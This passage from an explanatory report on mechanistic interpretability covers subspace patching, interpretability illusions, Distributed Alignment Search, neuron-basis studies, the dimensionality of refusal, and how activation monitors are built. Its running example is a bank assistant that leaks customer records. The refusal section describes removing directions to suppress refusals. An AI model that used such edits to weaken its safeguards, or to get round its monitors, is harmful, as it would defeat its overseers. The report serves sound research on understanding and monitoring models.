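An English verb must agree with its subject, as in "The key to the cabinets is", not "are". Schiffman extracted a core for this choice from six language models. The performance measure is AUC, here the probability that the model leans more toward a plural verb on a prompt with a plural subject than on one with a singular subject. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the model always leans more toward a plural verb on the prompt with the singular subject.

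| Model | Intact | Core kept | Core removed | Core flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

In every model the core is a single direction, and it passes all three tests. After "The key next to the cabinets", flipping it lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman flipped it while GPT-2 Medium was generating text freely, the model produced "all men is created equal". Errors also appeared with "has" and "have", which were not used to find the direction.

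Surprisingly, the table shows that the models do better with only the core than intact, and worse than chance with the core removed. The prompts probably explain both results, because each one pairs the subject with a second noun of the opposite number, like "cabinets" after "key". If the rest of the activation carries the second noun's number, it would make the wrong verb more likely. Keeping only the core would remove this effect, and removing the core would leave nothing to counteract it.

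The core also sits late in every model. It is at the last layer in GPT-2 Large and Gemma 2, and no earlier than layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1. A one-dimensional result is less surprising this late, because a single score could depend on only one direction if everything after the layer were linear. Schiffman checked GPT-2 Large one layer earlier, where the remaining computation is not linear, and the second direction still had only about 1/2,500 of the first one's strength. Even so, a direction this close to the output holds the model's conclusion about grammatical number and reveals little about how the model worked out which noun was the subject.

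### Two sites for an indirect object

The second task, indirect object identification, takes several steps. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model has to detect that John appears twice and output "Mary".

Schiffman first looked only at the last token. Keeping only a core of 7 to 21 dimensions, depending on the model, preserved the behaviour perfectly. Flipping the core reversed the behaviour almost perfectly, with an AUC of at most 0.015, while removing it left an AUC between 0.80 and 1.00. As in the 2a + b example, the core was sufficient for the behaviour and could control it, but was not necessary.

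So Schiffman added a second site, the token where the name repeats, and compared pairs of prompts that differ only in which name repeats. The sizes below are totals over both sites.

| Model | Size of activation | Dimensions that suffice | Dimensions to remove | AUC after removal, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 6 | 16 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 24 | 49 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 23 | 62 | 0.60 |
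| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 24 | 67 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 26 | 143 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,120 | 51 | 108 | 0.68 |

Breaking the task took roughly two to six times as many dimensions as performing it. Schiffman counted the task as broken once the AUC fell to 0.55 on the prompts used to set the sizes. The three largest models kept some of the ability on sentences and names not used in the search, so their cores are only approximately necessary.

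Removing random subspaces of the same sizes left the AUC at 0.98 or higher. A better comparison is the same number of principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Keeping only those components preserved the behaviour in all six models, with an AUC of at least 0.97, but removing them left the AUC between 0.64 and 1.00. The sufficiency test, which keeps only the chosen subspace, is therefore easy to pass, and an engineer who wants to prevent a behaviour should give more weight to removal.

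The same experiment shows that a direction can predict a behaviour without reliably controlling it. At the repeated name, a single direction predicts the right answer with an AUC above 0.99. Shifting activations along that direction did not reliably reverse the answer, and the AUC stayed between 0.45 and 1. The answer reversed in all six models only after Schiffman added a second vector, the difference between the two names.

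### Redundancy

Breaking a model's ability to do a task can require removing more dimensions than the model needs to do it. Schiffman found one possible reason in small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 53, which is like adding hours on a 53-hour clock. These models first memorised their training examples, then suddenly learned to solve new ones around the 800th pass through the data. A compact core appeared at that point and grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50 over the next 19,000 passes. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed the same, but the number that had to be removed to break it rose sharply.

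The cause appears to be weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. When Schiffman switched it off shortly after the models had learned to generalise, the cores stayed small. A model can do this sum with any of 26 rotations, each in its own plane. Suppose a correct answer needs a total strength of 1, all the rotations used contribute equally, and the penalty is the sum of the squared strengths. The penalty is then 1 for one rotation at strength 1, 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 for two at strength 1/2, and only 1/26 for all 26 at strength 1/26. The penalty therefore favours many copies, and 26 planes take up 52 dimensions.

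Schiffman suggests only tentatively that the same process explains the gap in the language models, and the experiments there do not test it.

### How a successful patch can mislead

Redundancy can make an important subspace look unnecessary. Conversely, an unimportant subspace can look important when patching it works only by activating a dormant pathway. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and attribute it to the combination of a disconnected direction, whose value varies across inputs but is not used by later parts of the model, and a dormant direction, whose value would affect the output if it changed but stays the same on ordinary inputs.

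Suppose one layer of the bank's assistant has just two coordinates. The first is 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben, and no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for both, but the assistant would disclose Ana's record if it rose above 0.4. Patching both coordinates from Ana to Ben moves Ben from (0, 0) to (1, 0). This doesn't change the assistant's behaviour, and neither does patching either coordinate alone, which is correct because this layer plays no part in the decision.

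Now patch along the diagonal, d = (1, 1)/√2. Ana's activation extends 0.71 along this line and Ben's extends 0, so the patch adds

0.71 × d = (0.5, 0.5)

to Ben's activation. The second coordinate rises to 0.5, and Ben gets the record. It looks as if the diagonal holds the customer's identity. In fact the patch used the difference in the first coordinate to push the second to a value it never normally has.

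A line at angle φ from the first axis would move the second coordinate by cos φ × sin φ. This is zero along either axis and largest at 45 degrees, so an automatic search for the direction with the greatest effect will find the diagonal.

Keeping, removing and flipping do not necessarily expose the problem. Makelov and colleagues built a toy network that turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and then outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third coordinate does the work, the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. Take the diagonal (1, 1, 0)/√2 and assume that inputs average zero. For x = 2:

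- keeping only the diagonal gives (1, 1, 0) and an output of 2
- removing it gives (1, −1, 2) and an output of 0
- flipping it gives (0, −2, 2) and an output of −2

The diagonal passes all three tests, but ACE would not have produced it. ACE builds a core from sums of observed activations, and the second coordinate of every observed activation is zero.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. Earlier research had found that the neurons of layer 8 contribute little to this task. These 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the activations of these neurons, and another in the residual stream just after them, to have the greatest effect on the model's choice of name. The table shows the percentage of the model's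 lead for the correct name that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Neurons of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three rows roughly agree. Among the neurons, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and patching all of them slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one. Finding such a direction is therefore weak evidence about what the layer has learned.

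### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, which Makelov and colleagues used to train the directions.

Wu and colleagues' main objection is that the test in the table's second row also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, everybody agrees that the third coordinate carries the input to the output. The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the rest is disconnected. Patching the third coordinate from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output to 5. Patching only the connected part changes it to 1.8, an effect 80% smaller. They conclude that useful directions often have a disconnected part, because activations naturally vary in ways that don't affect later layers.

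The objection holds for the toy network. The same calculation for the diagonal gives 2.6, so the test even rates the misleading direction above the faithful one. Rescaling the connected parts to length 1 first gives exactly 5 for both directions. The test can't separate them because the toy network's output depends on only one direction, and the connected part of any vector has to lie along it. The test is less limited in GPT-2's layer, which has 768 connected dimensions, because connected parts there can differ in direction as well as length.

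Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The direction among the neurons changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, compared with 70% for the residual stream in their replication, and they read 4% as a failure to find anything. However, a patch could halve the model's preference for its original answer without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of this size still matters, because several components contribute to the answer and three such shifts together would change it. In a second experiment, on facts like the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction need not work for any other fact. The experiment on names does not have this weakness, since Makelov and colleagues tested that direction on new names and sentences.

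The remaining disagreement is partly about description. In the two-coordinate bank example, patching the diagonal raises the second coordinate by 0.5, and patching the perpendicular line lowers it by 0.5. One could say that the layer contains two real mediators that always cancel, or that it contains none. Makelov and colleagues think the first description is unlikely, because the same argument would imply cancelling pairs in nearly every layer between two communicating parts of a model. The result with random weights supports their view. Under either description, an edit along the diagonal would change the assistant's behaviour, but the patch can't support the claim that the assistant normally uses the diagonal to decide who gets the record.

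### Tests that guard against the problem

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where no signal can bypass the patch at that token. Huang and Hahn followed this advice and, as a second safeguard, chose subspaces that share as little information as possible instead of those with the largest effect. The diagonal and its perpendicular both carry information about whether the customer is Ana or Ben, so this method would not split the space that way.

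Another safeguard is to compare the effect of patching the subspace with the effect of patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have an opposite effect. For example, suppose the output is h₁ + h₂ and patching the whole activation changes it by (1, 0), which changes the output by 1. Patching only along the line that bisects the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes the output by 1.207, and patching only along the perpendicular line changes it by −0.207.

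In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction to change the model's verdict on a film review, and it had three times the effect of swapping the whole activation. When they trained directions to match the effect of the full swap rather than to maximise their own, most of the excess disappeared, so it had come mainly from the training objective.

A larger effect than the whole activation's is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. The residual-stream direction of Makelov and colleagues also had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%), yet it passed their other checks. The comparison also misses some cases, such as the diagonal in the toy network, which has exactly the same effect as the whole activation.

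In this example, neither patch produces an activation that could occur naturally. Patching the diagonal from 5 into 1 gives (3, 2, 1), but the second coordinate is zero on every real input. Patching the third coordinate gives (1, 0, 5), whose first and third coordinates would be equal on any real input. The difference is that the output depends on the second coordinate but not on the first. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), one of whom also signed the reply, draw this distinction more generally in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They call an unnatural activation harmless if what is unnatural about it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it switches on hidden pathways.

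Unnatural activations are hard to avoid. If ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found unnatural activations with all three common intervention methods they examined. They then penalised such activations while searching for a subspace in a model with 7 billion parameters. The patched activations moved closer to ordinary ones, and the interventions remained just as accurate.

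## How a subspace is located and its size determined

Tests for mediation need a candidate subspace, which must be chosen from the infinitely many in an activation space with thousands of dimensions. Schiffman's Algorithmic Core Extraction finds one using the model's activations and the gradients of a chosen output. Distributed Alignment Search starts from a researcher's guess about a variable, while neighbor distance minimization doesn't need a guess. The number of dimensions in the resulting subspace depends partly on the method and partly on the criterion for success.

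### Distributed Alignment Search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which Makelov and colleagues later used to train their misleading directions. DAS begins with a hypothesis in the form of a small program. For the bank's assistant, the program might check whether the user owns the account and whether the user is asking for the record, then disclose the record if both are true. The search then has five steps.

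1. Collect pairs of inputs, a base and a source. For each pair, use the program to work out the right answer on the base if one variable had its value from the source. Suppose Ben asks for Ana's record (base) and Ana asks about opening hours (source). Giving the ownership variable its source value should turn the refusal into a disclosure.
2. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, k.
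3. Start with a random rotation R. Rotate the activations on both inputs, overwrite the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the model finish.
4. Compare the model's answer with the program's prediction, and adjust R by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce the error. The model's own weights stay fixed.
5. Count how often the two answers agree. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

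Step 3 is the interchange intervention (h − Ph) + Ph′ from before, except that the search has to learn the projection P.

A small network from the same paper shows why the rotation matters. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only if both are 1. In the bank's terms, x₁ could mean that the user owns the account and x₂ that the user asks for the record. The network turns the inputs by 20 degrees,

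h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and answers yes if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 > 0. An owner who asks for the record scores 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, which is a yes. A stranger who asks scores −0.34 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −1.20.

Copying h₁ from the owner to the stranger changes the score to 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still a no, although the program predicts a yes. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees gives coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂, and copying the first of those instead gives 0.08, a yes, as predicted. The network therefore does have a separate variable for ownership, and the first attempt failed only because it copied along the wrong axis.

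In a trained network with 16 numbers per layer, Geiger and colleagues looked for two variables, each recording whether a pair of objects was identical. With eight dimensions per variable, every swap had the predicted effect. In an exhaustive search through groups of neighbouring neurons, the best result was 60% of swaps.

### How DAS sets the size

DAS doesn't determine k, so the researcher tries several values and compares the accuracies. Geiger and colleagues did this with BERT, an early Google language model with 768 numbers per activation, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. Their program had one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether a word in the first sentence implies its counterpart in the second, as "taxi" implies "car". At layer 9, the accuracy was 96% with 64 dimensions per variable, 99% with 128 and 100% with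 256. So each variable occupies a twelfth or a third of the space, depending on whether 96% accuracy is enough.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced the manual search over k, the subspace's dimension, with a learned mask that gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and the rotation together. This saves a lot of computation, but researchers still have to choose how much accuracy to give up for a smaller subspace.

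A subspace can also score high accuracy without representing the variable it was meant to capture. Geiger and colleagues ran a second search inside the BERT subspace for the relation "this word implies that one" and found that it split almost perfectly into two parts, each holding one of the words rather than the relation itself. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the original test gives the same result in either case. In the 16-number network, the same check failed to split the variable, which suggests that this network does represent sameness.

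The bank would need this check because a DAS search for "the user owns the requested record" could return a subspace that only holds the user's position u and the record owner's position s separately. All the swaps would work, but no linear probe on that subspace could detect a mismatch between u and s.

DAS can also find structure that training did not put there. Geiger and colleagues ran it on networks with random weights, which got the task right only half the time, no better than chance. The search did not improve accuracy in small networks, but it raised accuracy above chance when the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the network's 16-number input, because a large space of random directions contains some that happen to shift the output towards the right answer. Language models have wide layers, so a DAS result means little without a test on new inputs and a comparison with the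 same search on a randomised model. The accuracies above for BERT and the small network come from the pairs used in training.

### A comparison with other methods

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared DAS with several alternatives on separate training and test sets. One task uses multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", followed by four lettered options. The hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position.

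The benchmark separates these variables by changing both the order of the options and their letters. Suppose the right answer is the fourth of the options A, B, C and D in the base, and the second of W, X, Y and Z in the source. The model should answer B, the second letter in the base, if the swap moves only the position, and X if it moves the letter itself.

The table shows the percentage of swaps that had the predicted effect in Llama 3.1 8B. The first number is an average over layers, and the number in parentheses is for the best layer.

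| What the method swaps | Position of the right answer | Country of a city | Carried one in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace found by DAS | 77 (91) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Selected coordinates of the activation | 66 (73) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 46 (68) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

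DAS had the highest average for every variable in the benchmark except the carry variable in Gemma 2. Mueller and colleagues find this unsurprising because only DAS adjusts its directions to fit the hypothesis. The other methods, except the one that swaps everything, take a fixed list of directions and learn which of them to swap. Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as a target for unsupervised methods.

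Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation, even though researchers train these autoencoders to find more meaningful units. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations in general, and that goal does not favour the directions that carry one particular variable.

For the carried 1 in addition, the hypothesis itself may be wrong. To add 17 and 25, a person writes down 2 and carries 1 to the tens. If the model does the same, replacing its carry with the one from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, should change 42 to 32. In Gemma 2 no method did better than chance, and in Llama 3.1 Mueller and colleagues saw only faint signs of success. We can't tell from a low score whether the models add in some other way or store the carry in a form that no flat subspace captures.

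*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a public competition built on this benchmark, found substantial improvements from methods that use nonlinear functions in training. This is some evidence that linear methods miss part of the structure. But if the map into the new coordinates is nonlinear, the part being swapped is no longer a subspace, and the formulas for projecting onto it and removing it don't apply. A more flexible search is also more likely to find accidental structure like that found in the random networks.

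The benchmark excludes every example that the model answers wrongly, because the aim is to explain how the model gets answers right. It would therefore exclude a leak at the bank. Mueller and colleagues suggest extending the benchmark to failures.

The main limitation of DAS is that someone must first suspect which variable matters. A bank that suspects the leaks depend on the customer's identity can search for a subspace that encodes identity. But if the leaks depended on something nobody had thought of, such as whether the user sounds distressed, the bank would still find an identity subspace and the leaks would continue.

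### Searching without a hypothesis

Huang and Hahn's neighbor distance minimization divides the whole activation space into subspaces before anyone interprets them. It builds on their observation that values that never occur together can share a subspace. When a subspace holds one variable, the activations projected into it should cluster around the few places that correspond to that variable's values, whereas mixing parts of different variables spreads them out. The method therefore searches for a division in which every projected activation has a close neighbour.

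1. Collect many activations from one layer.
2. Apply a rotation R and cut the resulting coordinates into small blocks of equal size.
3. Within each block, find the distance from every activation to its nearest neighbour, and adjust R to make the average distance smaller.
4. From time to time, estimate the mutual information between blocks, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. Divide it by the combined size of the two blocks, and merge them if the result exceeds a threshold.
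5. Stop when no pair exceeds the threshold.

In the bank example, Ana is at (1, 0), Ben at (0, 1), Chloe at (−1, 0) and Dev at (0, −1). Each customer contributes one activation, and each block is a single coordinate. On the first coordinate, Ana is at 1 and her nearest neighbours, Ben and Dev, are at 0, so the distance is 1. On the second, she and Chloe are both at 0, so the distance is 0. Her total is therefore 1, and by symmetry so is everyone else's. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate is either 0.71 or −0.71, and two customers share each value. All the distances are then 0, so the method chooses the rotated axes over the original ones.

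Huang and Hahn explain the preference in terms of entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a quantity is. With four equally likely customers, the customer's identity has 2 bits of entropy. On the original axes, each coordinate takes the values 1, 0 and −1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so it has 1.5 bits. The two coordinates add up to 3 bits, 1 more than the identity has, so they share 1 bit of information. On the rotated axes, each coordinate has 1 bit and they share none. Rotation does not change the entropy of the whole space, so lowering the sum of the blocks' entropies must reduce the information they share.

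The rotated coordinates share no information, so step 4 would not merge them, and the method would report two one-dimensional subspaces instead of an identity plane. With hundreds of customers evenly spaced around a circle, no rotation would make the coordinates independent, and the method should merge them into a plane. The number of dimensions the method assigns to identity can therefore depend on which customers are in the data.

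### The test on GPT-2

Huang and Hahn tested the method on small artificial networks where they knew the true division, and it came close in every configuration they tried. For GPT-2 Small, they relied on earlier research that had established what information certain layers carry when the model handles indirect objects or completes a span of years with a later year. They then scored how concentrated the effects of swapping single subspaces were, and counted any score above 0.6 as satisfactory.

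Neighbor distance minimization scored an average of 0.71 over five such tests, with and without adjustments for the subspaces' size and variance. Groups of similar sparse autoencoder features scored 0.56, principal components 0.38 or 0.32 depending on their order, and a random rotation 0.21. All four methods divided the space into blocks of the same sizes.

The lead over the autoencoder features is less secure than it looks from these averages. Huang and Hahn tuned their method's settings on the same five tests, which would raise its score somewhat. In two of the tests, the autoencoder features also had a more concentrated effect before adjustment, by 0.73 to 0.63 for the subject's position and 0.74 to 0.50 for its name. The lead over the random rotation is probably too large to be explained by the choice of settings.

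### Stored knowledge and knowledge from the prompt

Huang and Hahn also tried the method on two larger models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1,536 numbers per activation. They wrote more than 500 prompts that each contradict a fact the model learned in training. For example, one prompt contains the false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed later by a question about the field of his prize. The model can answer "Literature", based on the prompt, or "Physics", based on its training. It gave the prompt's answer about 60% of the time.

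The experiment used two altered versions of each prompt. Replacing Planck with an invented name throughout leaves the model with no stored facts to retrieve about that name, but it can still copy from the prompt. If only the first mention is replaced, the prompt no longer contains information about Planck's prize, so the model has to rely on stored facts. Huang and Hahn then copied activations from each altered version into the original run, one subspace at a time.

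One subspace with 256 dimensions affected only the use of memory. When its contents came from the version with an invented name throughout, the model always followed the prompt, and when they came from the other version, it answered from memory as often as before. A subspace with 64 dimensions affected only copying from the prompt. When the space was divided in other ways, subspaces that affected one source of knowledge tended to affect the other too. Dividing the space by neighbor distance thus separated the two mechanisms without any information about what they were.

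Nobody has worked out in detail how Qwen2.5 answers such questions, so these results don't establish that the two subspaces contain the complete mechanisms. Huang and Hahn also replaced a subspace's contents at every token at once, which shows that the subspace matters somewhere in the text but not at which tokens.

### Whether 256 dimensions is small

A monitor can easily read 256 numbers instead of 1,536, but deleting a subspace of that size could damage unrelated features. In a space with d dimensions, a random subspace of dimension k contains on average k/d of the squared length of any given vector. Deleting a random subspace with 256 of the 1,536 dimensions would therefore remove, on average, a sixth of the squared length of every unrelated feature direction. By the same estimate, deleting the subspace with 64 dimensions would remove about 4%, and deleting the 68 to 73 dimensions out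 of 4,096 that Tang and colleagues used to restore a skill would remove less than 2%. Real features aren't placed at random, so the damage could be much smaller or much larger.

The true number could also be well below 256. Neighbor distance minimization must put every dimension into some block, including dimensions that no variable uses. In these experiments, it also started with blocks of at least 32 dimensions and could only enlarge them. Huang and Hahn expect that a variable with few values, like sentiment, occupies a tiny subspace that their search would not separate out. A circle of customers would need only two dimensions, but this version of the method would give at least 32.

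Researchers could first divide the activation space without using a hypothesis, which would give them candidate subspaces of 256 dimensions. They could then use DAS to search inside one for the few dimensions that carry a particular variable.

### Blocks that switch on together

Another drawback of perpendicular blocks is that only 48 blocks of 32 dimensions fit in a 1,536-dimensional space. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a model represents far more than 48 features, in subspaces that overlap.

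Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, developed an alternative that allows overlap. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) describes a variant of the sparse autoencoder whose units are blocks of directions. In the basic version, a linear map turns an activation into a long list of numbers, grouped into blocks of, say, 16. The network computes the length of each block, keeps the few longest, sets the rest to zero, and rebuilds the activation from what remains. Training reduces the reconstruction error. All 16 numbers in a kept block can vary freely, so a block can represent a curve or surface that an ordinary sparse autoencoder would split into separate directions.

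Fel and colleagues applied this to DINOv3, a vision model, and to an image generator. One block in DINOv3 responds to hands holding an object, and the position within the block runs from the wrist to the fingertips. They then used the stable rank to measure how much of each block the model uses. In its standard form, the stable rank adds up the squared strengths of the activations along each perpendicular direction and divides the sum by the largest of them. Sixteen equally strong directions give 16, and one dominant direction gives about 1. Across 32,000 blocks in DINOv3, most had a stable rank between 2 and 4, and few exceeded 4.

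This is the best available evidence that typical features need more than one dimension but not many more. It is of limited use for edits, because the stable rank gives little weight to weak directions. If the squared strengths in a block are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 8/4 = 2, but removing the feature completely requires removing all four directions.

The figures also come from image models. Fel and colleagues point out that pictures show a three-dimensional world in two dimensions, which could explain their numbers. Language has no obvious limit of this kind. Engels and colleagues found few such features in GPT-2, though their method may have missed some.

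### How many dimensions refusal has

Researchers have studied the size of the subspace for refusing harmful requests more than that of any other safety behaviour. In 2024 the usual account was that a single direction mediates refusal. But in 2025, *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* examined how Llama 3 8B's activations shift as safety training teaches it to refuse, and found that the shifts occupied several perpendicular directions. One dominant direction governed refusal. Smaller ones represented recognisable features of the request, such as a hypothetical story or role-play, and strengthened or weakened the dominant direction. By 2026, researchers had described refusal as multi-dimensional in Qwen models too, including some that reason at length before they answer.

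The two accounts can be reconciled. The bank's assistant discloses a record if the score 3z₁ + 2z₃ − 4 is above 0, where z₁ depends on the user's identity and z₃ on whether the user requests a record. The score changes only along the direction (3, 0, 2). When Ben chats about opening hours, he is at (0, 1, 0) and his score is −4. Replacing his component along this direction with Ana's component from when she asks for her record moves him to (1.15, 1, 0.77). His score is then 3.46 + 1.54 − 4 = 1, the same as hers.

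The decision to disclose has one dimension, while the variables that determine it have two, or three counting the whole identity plane. All of these numbers are correct, and which one DAS returns depends on whether the hypothesis is about disclosure, the request, or who the customer is. Likewise, a model could combine several features of a request into one direction that decides whether it refuses. That direction would describe the decision, and the individual features would describe the reasons for it.

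This fits the finding that the smaller directions act on the dominant one, but that finding isn't the whole explanation, because removing a single direction suppressed refusals in Llama 3 but not in Gemma 2.

A developer can predict a refusal or a leak from the direction of the decision alone, but needs the other directions to find out why it happens. Those may be easier to read in earlier layers, before the model has combined them.

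### Neurons instead of rotated subspaces

Almost every method so far looks for directions that don't line up with individual neurons, because many researchers had concluded that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Mueller and colleagues explain in their survey of mediators that anyone can switch off a neuron without adding anything to the model, but a rotated subspace requires an extra component, such as a classifier or an autoencoder, which someone has to train and which may introduce its own errors. If neurons are understandable as they are, much of this work may be unnecessary.

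Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described with about as few neurons as autoencoder features. Cammarata (2026) estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

Cammarata also offers an explanation for neurons that only appear to have unrelated functions. One neuron first learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two unrelated functions. The estimate of 90% comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis. The figure also depends on the weakest activation counted and on how similar two functions must be to count as one.

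In the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, a second model could distinguish text that makes the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons still had several unrelated functions.

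It is unclear how far the first of these results generalises. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its components on each token, and the 92.2% figure excludes one component that is always on. inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in error in ordinary models and had to keep a much larger share of their neurons, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest.

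Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons contribute to the output rather than what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a later layer doesn't need a new dictionary.

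Some researchers doubt the optimistic conclusion. *MIT Technology Review* collected reactions to Cammarata's essay, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University, one of the developers of DAS, considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Researchers can have a clear description of a single neuron without knowing how thousands of them work together.

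DAS beat the selected coordinates in nearly every MIB test, but this does not necessarily count against neurons in the 2026 studies, where the word has a different meaning. Mueller and colleagues call any single number in an activation a neuron, including the coordinates of the residual stream. The 2026 studies use the word for units inside a layer that fire and then add a fixed vector to the stream. This vector usually points in a direction that is not one of the stream's coordinates. So if the neurons are clean, researchers still need rotated directions in the residual stream, but they can read a large set of them off the model's weights instead of training a search to find them.

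Testing only individual neurons would help with the problem that Makelov and colleagues identified, in which a search finds a misleading direction that combines an unused coordinate with a dormant one. Testing neurons one at a time rules out such combinations.

Neurons have two drawbacks for finding a small subspace. First, a single fact involves many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of these represented related concepts. If 300 neurons help to represent that the user is Ana, and their output vectors are linearly independent, the vectors span 300 dimensions, even if later layers read only two. Second, attention layers also write to the stream. They bring in information from earlier tokens, so if Ana gave her name at the start of the conversation, they would have to carry it forward.

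Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their descriptions and outputs, without labelled examples. They found that these neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

Interpretable neurons and multi-dimensional subspaces can also describe the same thing. Cammarata and others found neurons in the image model InceptionV1 that each respond to curves at one particular angle, and what these neurons do is well established. Fel and colleagues later found a single block in the same model that represents the whole range of angles, with each neuron covering only a section of it. If the bank's assistant represented its customers this way, an engineer might fully understand the neuron that fires for Ana and still need the whole identity plane to move a user from her position to Ben's.

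## What a monitor can learn from a subspace

A monitor can read a subspace in every conversation without changing what the model does. How informative the readings are about leaks depends on whether the model uses the subspace and on how rare leaks are. No experiment on the model can determine how rare they are.

### From activations to an alarm

The monitor works in six steps.

1. Read the activation h at a chosen layer and at chosen token positions.
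2. Project it onto the subspace, which gives the k numbers Qᵀh.
3. Turn these numbers into a score for the token, such as s = w·(Qᵀh) + b, where researchers fit the weights w and the offset b to labelled examples.
4. Combine the scores of the tokens into one.
5. Raise an alarm if the combined score exceeds a threshold, which researchers set on conversations held out from training.
6. Act on the alarm.

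Researchers usually choose the layer by trial and error. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tried three layers for a monitor of Reflection AI's model Beam and kept the one that worked best on held-out data. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 together and got consistently worse results when they used fewer.

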